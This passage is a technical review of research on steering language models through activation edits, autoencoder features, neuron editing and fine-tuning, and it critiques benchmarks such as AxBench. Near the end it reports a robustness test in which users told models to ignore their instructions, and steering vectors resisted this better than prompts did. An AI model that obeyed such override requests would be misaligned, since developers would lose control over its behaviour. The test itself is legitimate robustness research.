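Comparisons between layers are less certain because of an oddity in the numbers. The anger results for Llama's layer 30 are all whole numbers of successes out of 203 prompts. For example, 76.35% is 155 out of 203. The paper presents the other five rows of the table as averages over six emotions, yet every figure also matches a whole number out of 203, to within a hundredth of a point. Such an average would match at most about one time in six, and 15 of these figures are below 100%, so coincidence is very unlikely. Those rows probably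 come from a single test set, perhaps for one emotion. If so, the drop from layer 20 to layer 30 partly reflects a change in what the researchers measured.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their study is narrow, covering only two models and six emotions. Emotions may also be unusually easy to test this way, because each has a common name that can serve as the search target.

### Does neuron editing miss the concept?

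The claim that features capture concepts and neurons capture patterns comes from a test of word probabilities. The researchers strengthened "anger" on the prompt "Your morning starts with your favorite breakfast. You feel" and averaged the probabilities of four groups of words over the next 20 tokens: synonyms of anger ("rage", "irritation", "fury" and "mad"), related words such as "frustration" and "yelling", antonyms such as "joy" and "happy", and unrelated words such as "banana" and "violin".

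Dividing each probability after the edit by the probability before it gives these ratios:

| Words | Neuron editing | Autoencoder feature | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anger" | 7.3 | 1,100 | 9.2 |
| Synonyms | 1.8 | 220 | 8.8 |
| Related words | 1.0 | 54 | 20 |
| Antonyms | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Unrelated words | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Han and colleagues interpret this as showing that neuron editing makes only the concept word more likely. The generated text fits that interpretation. The narrator still feels great and ready to take on the day after neuron editing, but is frustrated about lack of sleep after the feature edit.

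The researchers mark neuron editing as having failed on synonyms, but the numbers are less clear-cut. The probability of synonyms rose 1.8-fold, while that of unrelated words fell by more than half. The feature edit was also much stronger. It multiplied the probability of "anger" by about 1,100, compared with 7 for neuron editing, so it would be expected to raise the synonyms more too. A fair test would first adjust the strengths until all three edits raised the probability of "anger" by the same factor.

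The steering vector and neuron editing nearly meet that condition, with increases of 9.2 and 7.3. The vector spreads its effect much more widely than neuron editing does. It raised synonyms almost as much as "anger" and related words twice as much. The feature edit is far more concentrated than the vector, relative to its effect on the concept word. If a concept edit should raise a whole family of words together, the vector does best on this prompt.

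The paper shows these probabilities for only one prompt, though. The averages also depend on the text each edited model has already written. Once a continuation contains "frustrated", similar words become more likely in the next sentence even if the edit has no further effect.

How neurons are chosen may matter more than the decision to edit them. Han and colleagues select neurons that raise the probability of the word "anger". In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead select neurons by how far each one pushes the residual stream along a direction for the emotion. They derived these directions for the same six emotions from texts that Llama-3.2-3B wrote when told to express each one. Editing the chosen neurons, together with attention heads chosen in a similar way, produced the intended emotion on 99.65% of test inputs, compared with 91.22% for adding the emotion directions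 as steering vectors.

That experiment, unlike Han and colleagues', used a model trained to follow instructions, edited several layers at once and included attention heads, so we can't attribute its result to the choice of neurons alone. Still, it shows that an edit acting through neurons can change the emotion of a text, not just the frequency of one word.

### How an edit becomes a list of neurons

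Han and colleagues compare the methods inside the model by asking which neurons would have had to change to produce each edit. For neuron editing, these are the 400 to 500 neurons the method selected for each emotion. For fine-tuning, the researchers rank the columns of the output matrix by relative change, the length of the change in a column divided by the column's original length.

Features and steering vectors don't touch the neurons of the edited layer, so the researchers have to work backwards. The layer adds Wn to the stream. To produce the injected change Δh through the neurons alone, their activities would have to change by some Δn with

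WΔn = Δh

They solve this with the pseudo-inverse of W, written W⁺, and divide each neuron's change by its current activity:

Δn = W⁺Δh

rⱼ = Δnⱼ / nⱼ

The ratio rⱼ measures how much neuron j would have to change relative to what it is already doing. The comparison ranks neurons by this ratio and keeps as many as neuron editing selected, so all the lists have the same length.

In Llama's layer 30, the lists for features and steering vectors had 66.39% of their neurons in common, and the lists for neuron editing and fine-tuning had 6.09%. The neuron editing list shared only 0.40% with the features list and 0.38% with the steering vectors list. Han and colleagues take these numbers as support for their two classes, and their abstract describes the overlap as high within both, though 6.09% is hard to call high.

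They also use the formulas to explain why features work best. A steering vector is fixed, whereas the change from a feature edit varies from token to token, which they say makes it more flexible. They call the two indirect methods, neuron editing and fine-tuning, static and expect them to do worse for that reason. But the changes these methods make to the residual stream depend on the neurons' current activities, so only the steering vector is static there. If varying with the input made an edit effective, both methods should beat the vector. Both did far worse at every layer except Gemma's layer 24, where neuron editing finished one point ahead.

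Their other explanation is that an autoencoder's dictionary holds many more directions than the stream has dimensions, and training separates those directions. A feature may therefore represent the concept more cleanly than an average over texts, which can contain redundant information. This is plausible, but none of the experiments separates this effect from the effects of differences in strength or layer.

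### One answer among many

The equation WΔn = Δh has many solutions. Llama's output matrix turns 14,336 neuron activities into 4,096 numbers, so the neuron activities can change along at least 10,240 dimensions without affecting the stream. Adding any such change to one solution gives another.

The toy network with three neurons shows how much this matters. Its output matrix has columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activities are 2, 1 and 0.1. To add (0, 1) to the stream, one could raise only neuron 2 by 1, or raise neuron 3 by 1 and lower neuron 1 by 1. The pseudo-inverse picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which changes the three neurons by −0.33, 0.67 and 0.33. All three solutions add the same vector, but neuron 3 doesn't change in the first and changes as much as any other neuron in the second.

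Choosing the smallest solution is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show which neurons the edit acts through, because the edit doesn't act through any of them.

### Division by activity favours quiet neurons

A more serious problem comes from dividing by nⱼ. The next table shows the formula's results for three directions in the toy network: the toy steering vector, a direction perpendicular to it, and the toy anger feature.

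| Injected change | Δn for neurons 1, 2, 3 | Δn divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.33, 0.67, 0.33 | −0.17, 0.67, 3.33 |
| (1, 0) | 0.67, −0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, −0.33, 3.33 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.13, 0.33, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.33, 4.67 |

Neuron 3 ranks first for all three directions, even though two of them are perpendicular, because its activity is only 0.1 and any change to it is large in relative terms. Wang and colleagues' ranking avoids this problem by multiplying a neuron's activity by its alignment with the direction, which puts neuron 2 first for (0, 1) and neuron 1 first for the other two.

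Nearly silent neurons are common in real models too. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, found that the activities inside the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B were sharply concentrated around zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They could generally delete more of the neurons' activities than of any other activities in the feed-forward layers before accuracy dropped by more than 1%.

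Two lists that divide by the same activities will therefore share many neurons whatever the edits do. Han and colleagues do not calculate how many, but the number can be estimated. Two random sets of 400 neurons out of 14,336 would overlap by 2.8% on average, and two sets of 500 by 3.5%, so an overlap of 66% looks very large by comparison.

But these lists are not random. Take two unrelated directions and let aⱼ and bⱼ be the changes they require of neuron j. Assume that these changes follow a normal distribution and that the activities cluster symmetrically around zero. A neuron's ratio exceeds some high threshold t only if the size of its activity is below |aⱼ|/t. It gets onto both lists only if its activity is below the smaller of |aⱼ| and |bⱼ|, divided by t. With both directions on the same scale, the expected overlap is the average of the smaller value divided by the average of either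 one:

E[min(|a|, |b|)] / E[|a|] = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

This holds if the ranking ignores signs. The paper's formula keeps them, so a neuron counts as shared only if both directions also require a change of the same sign, which halves the expected overlap to about 29%. Two unrelated directions could therefore share between 29% and 59% of their neurons, depending on how the researchers' program treats signs.

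The reported 66% is above both figures, so features and steering vectors probably do have something in common, as expected of directions that both make text angrier. But the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the baseline were 3%. The overlap also stays between 65% and 68% for all six emotions in Llama's layer 30, for Llama's layer 20 and for Gemma's layer 24. Directions from two different methods should agree better for some emotions than for others, so the nearly constant overlap suggests that the ranking rule produces much of it. The researchers could have settled this by running the same calculation on random directions, but they report no such control.

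### Why the two classes barely overlap

The division by activity may also explain the near-zero overlaps between classes. If the neurons selected by neuron editing were unrelated to those selected by the feature and vector methods, the lists would still share about 3% of neurons by chance. They share only about 0.4%, which is too little for chance to explain.

The two scoring rules favour different neurons. Neuron attribution measures how much probability the target word would lose if a neuron were switched off. Switching off a nearly inactive neuron changes almost nothing, so attribution favours active neurons, while the ratio rⱼ favours less active ones. The lists would therefore differ even if the two edits injected similar vectors.

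The 6.09% overlap between neuron editing and fine-tuning is about twice the chance level, and the overlap at the other layers of both models is between 5% and 9%. Neuron activity could also explain some of this overlap. In plain gradient descent, each example changes a column of the output matrix in proportion to its neuron's activity, so training also tends to change the columns of active neurons most. If both methods tend to act on active neurons, they would overlap somewhat even without a shared mechanism for emotion.

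Switching neurons off would test their role more directly. Wang and colleagues did this and found that removing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the model's internal representation of an emotion, while removing up to 128 had little further effect. *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (2025) reports less consistent results for recognising emotions in text. Removing the neurons assigned to an emotion sharply reduced accuracy for some emotions, but left it largely intact or even improved it for others. Han and colleagues report no such test for the neurons they assign to features and vectors, but they propose using their lists to track a concept as a model changes during further training. A list full of inactive neurons would be unreliable for this, because it could change whenever different neurons happened to be inactive.

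### Effects on general ability

The researchers also tested the models on five standard benchmarks, with the edits in the deep layers, and concluded that editing rarely harms general ability. On Llama, all four edits seemed to improve the average score. Nearly all of that improvement comes from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short text. The unedited model scored 0.60 and the edited ones scored between 0.75 and 0.79. It would be surprising if four different edits for emotion all improved the model's ability at this task so much.

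The likely cause is that the table compares plain accuracy before the edit with length-normalised accuracy after it. The standard way to run HellaSwag is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible endings. Longer endings tend to have lower probabilities, so many researchers use a second score, which EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* defines as each ending's log-probability divided by its length in bytes. Llama-3-8B's plain accuracy is 60.17%, the figure that *EfficientQAT* (2024) lists and that Han and colleagues give for the unedited model. Its length-normalised accuracy is about 79%, which is close to the edited models' scores.

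With 79% as the baseline, the apparent gains disappear. The unedited average rises from 0.634 to about 0.67, and all four edits lower it, by between 0.6 and 2.9 points. Fine-tuning and neuron editing lower it least, and editing the autoencoder feature lowers it most.

Scores on the science questions in the ARC benchmark show a similar difference on both models. The feature edit lowered the score by 4.5 points on Gemma and 4.3 on Llama. The steering vector lowered it by 3.5 and 7.2 points, and neuron editing lowered it by 0.3 and 2.2. Fine-tuning raised it slightly. The edits that changed emotion most on Llama thus also did the most damage to unrelated answers. On Gemma, the vector lowered the score more than neuron editing did, but controlled emotion no better at layer 24.

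## Why do side-by-side tests disagree about which method is best?

In a 2025 experiment by Han and colleagues, editing an autoencoder feature changed emotion more reliably than adding a steering vector did, at every layer where both methods had a result. *AxBench*, also from 2025, ranks steering vectors above feature edits, and puts both far behind prompting and fine-tuning. The two tests differ in how the feature is picked, how the competing methods are trained and tuned, and what counts as success. Researchers have since varied these choices, and some of the choices affect the results more than the kind of edit does.

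### How AxBench scores an edit

The benchmark starts from short descriptions of concepts, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos", taken from Neuronpedia, a public website with labels that a language model wrote for autoencoder features. The team took 500 descriptions for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models (layers 10 and 20 of the 2B version, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B version). For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contain it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast.

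One track of the benchmark tests detection. Each method scores every passage for how strongly the concept is present, and the benchmark reports the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it (random guessing would give 0.5).

The other track tests steering. The edited model answers ten general instructions per concept, and a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept (c), whether it addresses the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

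score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. If the concept is gambling, a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions it scores zero, and so does gibberish about casinos. For each concept, the team tried 14 edit strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

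As a baseline, the team had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt telling the model to include the concept, then put that prompt before the user's request. The table averages the results over the four places.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
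| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

LoReFT trains a low-rank change to the model's activations on the prompt's tokens. ReFT-r1, introduced with the benchmark, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it.

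A direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for steering the model to produce it. The linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's activity, ranks near the top for detection and near the bottom for steering. Using the training data to find a better feature for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

According to the benchmark's subtitle, "even simple baselines" beat autoencoders, but for difference in means the margin is smaller than the averages suggest. It won 58.7% of the concept-by-concept comparisons with autoencoders, counting each tie as half a win.

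Part of the conflict with Han and colleagues comes from the scoring. They recorded only whether the target emotion rose, so an edit that makes a text angrier but also makes it stop responding to the prompt passes their test and can score zero on *AxBench*. The two teams also used different kinds of evidence to choose their features.

### Which feature the editor picks

Neuronpedia's labels describe the texts that activate a feature. Han and colleagues instead turned up each candidate feature and looked at the word the model repeated, which is evidence about the feature's effect on the output.

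Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this difference explains much of the poor showing of autoencoders. They separate input features, which respond to a pattern in the text the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's direction by the model's final matrix and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. They then compute

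P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is that token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature turned far up, minus P without the edit.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At moderate strength it didn't steer the text towards its concept, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair. Among 100 random features from each layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and those in the last third mostly had high output scores, but few features had both.

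Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as *AxBench* reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
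| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the strictest filter, features overtake difference in means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but remain behind LoRA and far behind prompting.

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared when they reran the test without the filter. They suggest that this gain may have come from drawing different instructions or from an unstable judge. An unstable judge is less likely, because *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* repeated the prompting baseline on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, almost the original score. Arad and colleagues didn't rerun the other methods, whose scores might also have risen.

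The filtered averages also appear to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500. In a separate experiment, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The higher average doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature fails the filter.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who labelled features with the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, report a larger improvement. On several of the site's forums, their features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA, but not as well as prompting. However, they tested their features on their own labels, such as "baseball", and compared the results with a LoRA score for Neuronpedia's descriptions. Prompting scored higher on their labels than on Neuronpedia's, so their concepts were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Removing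 the output score from their selection procedure reduced performance only modestly. Good labels may therefore explain much of the improvement that Arad and colleagues credit to output features.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Training can split one concept over several similar features, and the neighbours of a top-ranked feature may steer about as well. The choice of feature can thus move an autoencoder from the bottom of the rankings to the middle, but the autoencoder does not match prompting in any of these tests.

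### Does the training objective matter more than the form of the edit?

*AxBench* reports a score of 0.024 for the trained steering vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, reports 0.788 for a vector trained for the same model, layer and concepts. Both teams trained the vector with the ordinary language-modelling objective, which makes responses containing the concept more probable.

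The training procedure changed. *AxBench* trained the vector at one strength and multiplied it by others only at test time. Wu, Yu and colleagues multiplied it by a randomly chosen strength at each training step, which made training much more stable. They also tried 72 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each method. With better training, a method that finished last by a wide margin would have come second, behind only prompting.

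They then replaced the objective itself. Their method, RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), uses pairs of responses to the same instruction: yᶜ contains the concept and y does not. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Δ⁺ = βℓ(yᶜ) − ℓ(y), with the vector added

Δ⁻ = β′ℓ(y) − ℓ(yᶜ), with the vector's direction removed from the activity

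Adding the vector should thus make the response with the concept more likely than the ordinary one, and removing the vector's direction should do the reverse. The weights β and β′ are at least 1 and grow when the unedited model gives the intended response a much lower probability than the other.

An earlier preference objective, BiPO, penalises the edited model for moving away from the original. Wu and colleagues argue that this works against the edit, because the original model gives very low probability to the desired responses, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, vectors trained with BiPO scored 0.217, against 0.788 for the language-modelling objective and 0.892 for RePS.

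The best form of edit changed with the size of the model, even when all of them used RePS:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.436 |

On the smallest model, the vector came last and both low-rank methods, LoRA and LoReFT, beat prompting. On the larger models, the vector was the best of the three. Wu and colleagues warn that a wider search for settings might raise the scores of LoRA and LoReFT. They tuned on only three concepts, which they had picked with the help of RePS-trained vectors, so the procedure may slightly favour those vectors.

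Xu and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison of forms. All their edits act at a single layer, whereas Wu and colleagues applied LoRA and LoReFT at four. They trained one feed-forward output matrix, a LoRA on that matrix, and a vector added to the residual stream, each with several objectives. One of these, SPLIT, is their own:

loss = λ₁Lₚ + λ₂Lₙ + γ max(0, θ − (Lₙ − Lₚ))

Lₚ and Lₙ are the model's losses on the answers with and without the concept, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. The first two terms keep both answers probable, which should preserve general ability. The last term pushes the model towards the concept until the answer with the concept leads by a margin θ. The table gives harmonic scores on ten *AxBench* concepts.

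| Training objective | Gemma-2-9B: one matrix | LoRA | Vector | Qwen2.5-7B: one matrix | LoRA | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO-style | 0.566 | 0.564 | 0.631 | – | – | – |
| Language modelling | 1.4538 | 1.5188 | 1.4487 | 1.1287 | 1.3175 | 1.5800 |
| RePS | 1.6362 | 1.6525 | 1.5550 | 1.4163 | 1.4013 | 1.6412 |
| SPLIT | 1.6225 | 1.6412 | 1.6475 | 1.4325 | 1.6362 | 1.6500 |

Difference in means, which involves no training, scored 1.0550 on Gemma and 0.9950 on Qwen.

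On Gemma, the objective clearly matters more than the form of the edit. Changing the form never moves the score by more than 0.1, while switching from the BiPO-style objective to SPLIT raises every form's score by about 1. The differences between forms under SPLIT are too small to interpret. There are 80 test items, eight per concept, and the vector's lead over LoRA is equivalent to a single answer improving from 1.5 to 2.

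The results on Qwen are different. Under the language-modelling objective, the vector beats the matrix edit by 0.45, more than any change of objective gains on that model. Under SPLIT, the vector still leads by 0.22. The results from Wu and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B don't fit a simple rule either. RePS adds 0.10 to the vector at layer 20 and 0.05 to LoRA, but the vector leads LoRA by 0.26.

So a bad objective can spoil any form of edit, and training usually beats averaging. Among reasonable objectives, neither the objective nor the form reliably matters more. Separating two well-trained edits can take many concepts. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, where a rank-8 LoRA scored 0.914 and a shift adapter, another trained edit, scored 0.867. The gap of 0.047 is probably real (its uncertainty interval is 0.021 to 0.072), but a test with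 ten concepts could easily miss it.

### Strength, layer and training data

A test that gives every model or method the same edit strength can produce an arbitrary ranking, because the best strength can differ between them. When *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered models towards using analogies, quality peaked at a strength of 1 and collapsed at 1.5 with Gemma-2, but was still improving at 2 with Qwen-2.5. Jørgensen and Hansen write that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but *AxBench* itself reports choosing the strength separately for each concept.

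Difference in means scores 40 to 50% lower on *AxBench* at the deeper layer of each model than at the shallower one. Han and colleagues' steering vectors also did worse at deeper layers, so a study that tests only deep layers will make vectors look worse. Wu and colleagues searched over layers for Gemma-3 and found drastic differences between layers.

The training texts may put difference in means at a particular disadvantage. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, and the two sets answered different instructions. The difference between their averages therefore reflects the concept, but also the differences between the two models' prose and between the two sets of instructions. Xu and colleagues used matched answers to the same question, which removes the difference in instructions. This may be one reason difference in means came much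 closer to the trained methods in their test.

Even matched texts vary in how well they express a concept. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) note that a plain average gives weak examples as much weight as strong ones, and that a few tokens can dominate it. They instead estimate how much each text contributes to the concept in the model. For the concept "giraffe", they measure how much more likely the model is to end a sentence about seeing something elegant and tall through a window with "striding giraffe" than with "soaring cloud". They then calculate how this difference would change if each text counted slightly more in training, and give more weight to the texts that would increase it most.

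One edit moves the model's activity towards a weighted set of texts with an affine map (multiply and add) instead of a single vector. It did better than earlier methods of the same type at reducing toxicity, introducing objects and making answers more truthful. How the editor weights the texts can therefore change a method's score even if the form of the edit stays the same.

### Why scores from different papers don't match

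A vector trained with RePS at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scores 0.892 in one paper and 1.5550 in another, on the same 0-to-2 scale. The second figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who used ten concepts instead of 500, a different judge (GPT-4.1-mini) and different test questions.

The test instructions probably explain much of the difference. *AxBench* tests steering with general instructions unrelated to the concept. Xu and colleagues took their instructions from the benchmark's training data, where they suit the concept's broad type, such as code or mathematics. An ordinary answer to a programming question will often contain a programming concept, even without steering. Xu and colleagues' unedited Gemma model already scores 0.4950, more than *AxBench* reports for difference in means on the same model and layer.

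Tests also differ in how long a response they allow, and Wu and colleagues found that almost all models score higher when the limit is higher. They kept the original limit of 128 tokens for Gemma-2 but allowed 768 for Gemma-3, so the higher scores of the larger Gemma-3 models partly reflect longer answers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* limits responses to 64 tokens and tests each concept on its own set of instructions, so its scores aren't comparable with the benchmark's.

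The judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found several texts that plainly matched the target topic but got a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates rated some aspects of the texts more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge's ratings are biased towards one method over another, and such a bias would be a more serious problem for a ranking.

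Finally, some comparisons leave out prompting, the strongest competitor. Neither Han and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested it, so the best method in their tables is best only among those that change the model's internals.

### When a test rewards a surface change

Fact editing has had a similar problem, with more serious consequences. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods that edit facts in a model's weights. In one example, an edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", which the standard tests count as success. It also gave "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

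They then reversed the edit, teaching the model that the language is *not* English, but it still answered "English" whether or not the question contained "not". All nine methods failed on negated questions across four datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Scores also fell sharply when the model had to say whether the new fact was true or false, a task where the right answer was no longer the word the edit had targeted.

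Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits mainly tie the last token of the name to the new word, largely regardless of the words in between. Standard tests don't detect this because they include no case where the new word would be wrong. How much of this failure comes from the edit depends on how often the unedited model also answers as if a "not" were absent.

Tests of concept editing can have the same fault. Arad and colleagues partly measure steering by how often the steered text contains the 20 tokens that the feature promotes. Features with high output scores do far better on this measure, but the output score already measures whether turning up the feature makes a token from that list more likely, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. The *AxBench* results are better evidence, because the judge reads the whole answer and also rates its relevance and fluency.

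Many *AxBench* concepts are about particular words, as the paper acknowledges, so an edit can earn a high concept rating by inserting those words. For detection, the benchmark includes difficult negative cases, which are passages that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. The steering track has no corresponding test of whether an edit leaves the concept out where it doesn't belong.

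### The current ranking

Prompting no longer ranks first in every part of *AxBench*. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit to imitate the changes that a steering prompt makes to the model's activity. The edit set a new record at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models, ahead of prompting and several versions of LoRA. It can beat the kind of prompt it imitates partly because its strength is adjustable. *AxBench* scores an edit at the best of 14 strengths for each concept, while prompting gets one attempt.

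Below that, the order on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 is prompting (1.075), vectors trained with RePS (0.892), LoReFT (about 0.76 to 0.78) and LoRA (about 0.6). Autoencoder features with high output scores reach 0.546 on the concepts that have such features, and difference in means reaches 0.322. On Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, prompting scores 1.547 and the best vector scores 1.269.

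Outside *AxBench*, prompting still usually beats editing. *From Geometry to Behavior* found that a prompt asking for analogies did better than an analogy vector on all seven instruction-tuned models tested. On Gemma-2-9B, the vector raised the overall score from 3.22 to 3.94, while the prompt raised it to 4.54. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that adding an edit to a prompt made models follow instructions more consistently than the prompt alone, although the text became less coherent in some models.

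The ranking of the prompt and the RePS vector reverses when a user tries to undo the control. Wu and colleagues tried to stop models from producing certain outputs, either with a prompt or by applying the vector negatively, and then had the user ask the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, the prompt scored at most 0.275 and the vector scored 0.734. Without such an attack, and on different concepts, the prompt scored 1.258 and the vector 1.031. A developer who expects hostile users could reasonably choose the vector even though it ranks lower on the main test.

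Researchers also publish new methods faster than they compare them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) classifies steering methods by ten properties, such as whether they adapt their strength to the input and whether they move the activity along a curve instead of a straight line. The original *AxBench* table and the comparisons by Wu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues include no methods that move it along a curve.

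## When is adding a vector equivalent to changing the weights?

If two edits add the same Δh on every input, they produce the same text, and any difference between their benchmark scores must come from how they were tested. Proving that two edits are equivalent would therefore settle some of the disputed rankings without another benchmark. Several groups have published such proofs since 2025. A few are exact but cover only the simplest edit or one token at a time. The others are approximations that hold only for small edits.

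### One formula for every edit

Xu and colleagues write every edit as adding ΔW to the matrix W of some step in the model, Δb to its constant term b, or both. Adding a steering vector v at strength s to the step's output is exactly equivalent to setting Δb = sv. For an input h, the unedited step outputs Wh + b, and the steered step outputs Wh + b + sv, the same as if its constant term were b + sv. This holds for every input and strength. If the step has no constant term, the edit adds one equal to sv.

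The other edits fit the formula less neatly. Doubling a neuron is a ΔW that repeats the neuron's column and is zero elsewhere. Setting an autoencoder feature to a constant C takes two versions of the formula. Where the feature is active, its activity is e·h + c₀, where e is its row of the encoder and c₀ its constant term. With the reconstruction error added back, the edit gives

h′ = h + (C − e·h − c₀)f = (I − feᵀ)h + (C − c₀)f

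where f is the feature's direction and I is the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is. So the edit changes both a matrix and a constant. Where the feature is inactive, the edit only adds the constant Cf.

A formula that covers every method can't rank them, because it doesn't specify which ΔW and Δb each method produces. An edit that can change both terms can do anything a steering vector can, so its best setting fits the training texts at least as well as the best vector does. But training may not find that setting, and a better fit to the training texts may not produce better answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the steering vector outscored the whole-matrix edit under both of the objectives where the matrix edit scored best.

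With this formula, it is also easy to mistake agreement on a few inputs for equivalence. In the toy network from earlier, the neurons' activities n were (2, 1, 0.1) on one input and (0.5, 2, 1) on another, and the steering edit added (0, 2) to both. The weight change ΔW = (0, 2)pᵀ, with p = (2/7, 3/7, 0), has exactly the same effect on these two inputs because p·n = 1 for both. But on an input where all three activities are zero, the weight change adds nothing, while the steering edit still adds (0, 2).

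In a layer with 14,336 neurons, one weight change can have the same effect as adding a steering vector on as many as 14,336 tokens, provided that the tokens' neuron activation vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). So agreement on a small test set is poor evidence that two edits are the same.

### Steering before and after a feed-forward layer

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask when steering can imitate fine-tuning. They start from the gated feed-forward layer that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. In this design, each neuron's activity is the product of two numbers:

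n = φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux

m = Wn

Here x is the layer's input, G and U are matrices, φ is a fixed function applied to each entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W is the output matrix, as before.

Suppose someone steers before the layer, by adding a small Δx to its input. To first order, which means ignoring squares and products of small changes, the output changes by

W[φ′(Gx) ⊙ Ux ⊙ GΔx + φ(Gx) ⊙ UΔx]

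Fine-tuning all three matrices slightly changes the output by

ΔW n + W[φ′(Gx) ⊙ Ux ⊙ ΔG x + φ(Gx) ⊙ ΔU x]

The brackets match term by term, with GΔx in place of ΔG x and UΔx in place of ΔU x. The term ΔW n, which comes from changing the output matrix, has no counterpart in the steering formula.

Even in a layer with a single neuron, adding a fixed vector to the input can fail to reproduce a weight change. Let φ be ReLU and let all three weights be 1, so that the layer outputs x² for positive x. Raising the output weight by 0.1 adds 0.1x² to the output, while shifting the input by Δx adds about 2xΔx. At x = 1 the weight change adds 0.1, which takes a shift of about 0.05 to match. At x = 2 it adds 0.4, which takes a shift of about 0.1, so no fixed shift works for both inputs. A shift of about 0.05x would work for every positive x, so the mismatch arises because the shift is fixed, not just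 because it is applied at the input.

Steering after the layer avoids the problem, since whatever it adds goes straight into the output. Adila and colleagues go one step further and steer after the whole block, once the model has added the layer's output to the residual stream. For a fixed vector this last step makes no difference, because

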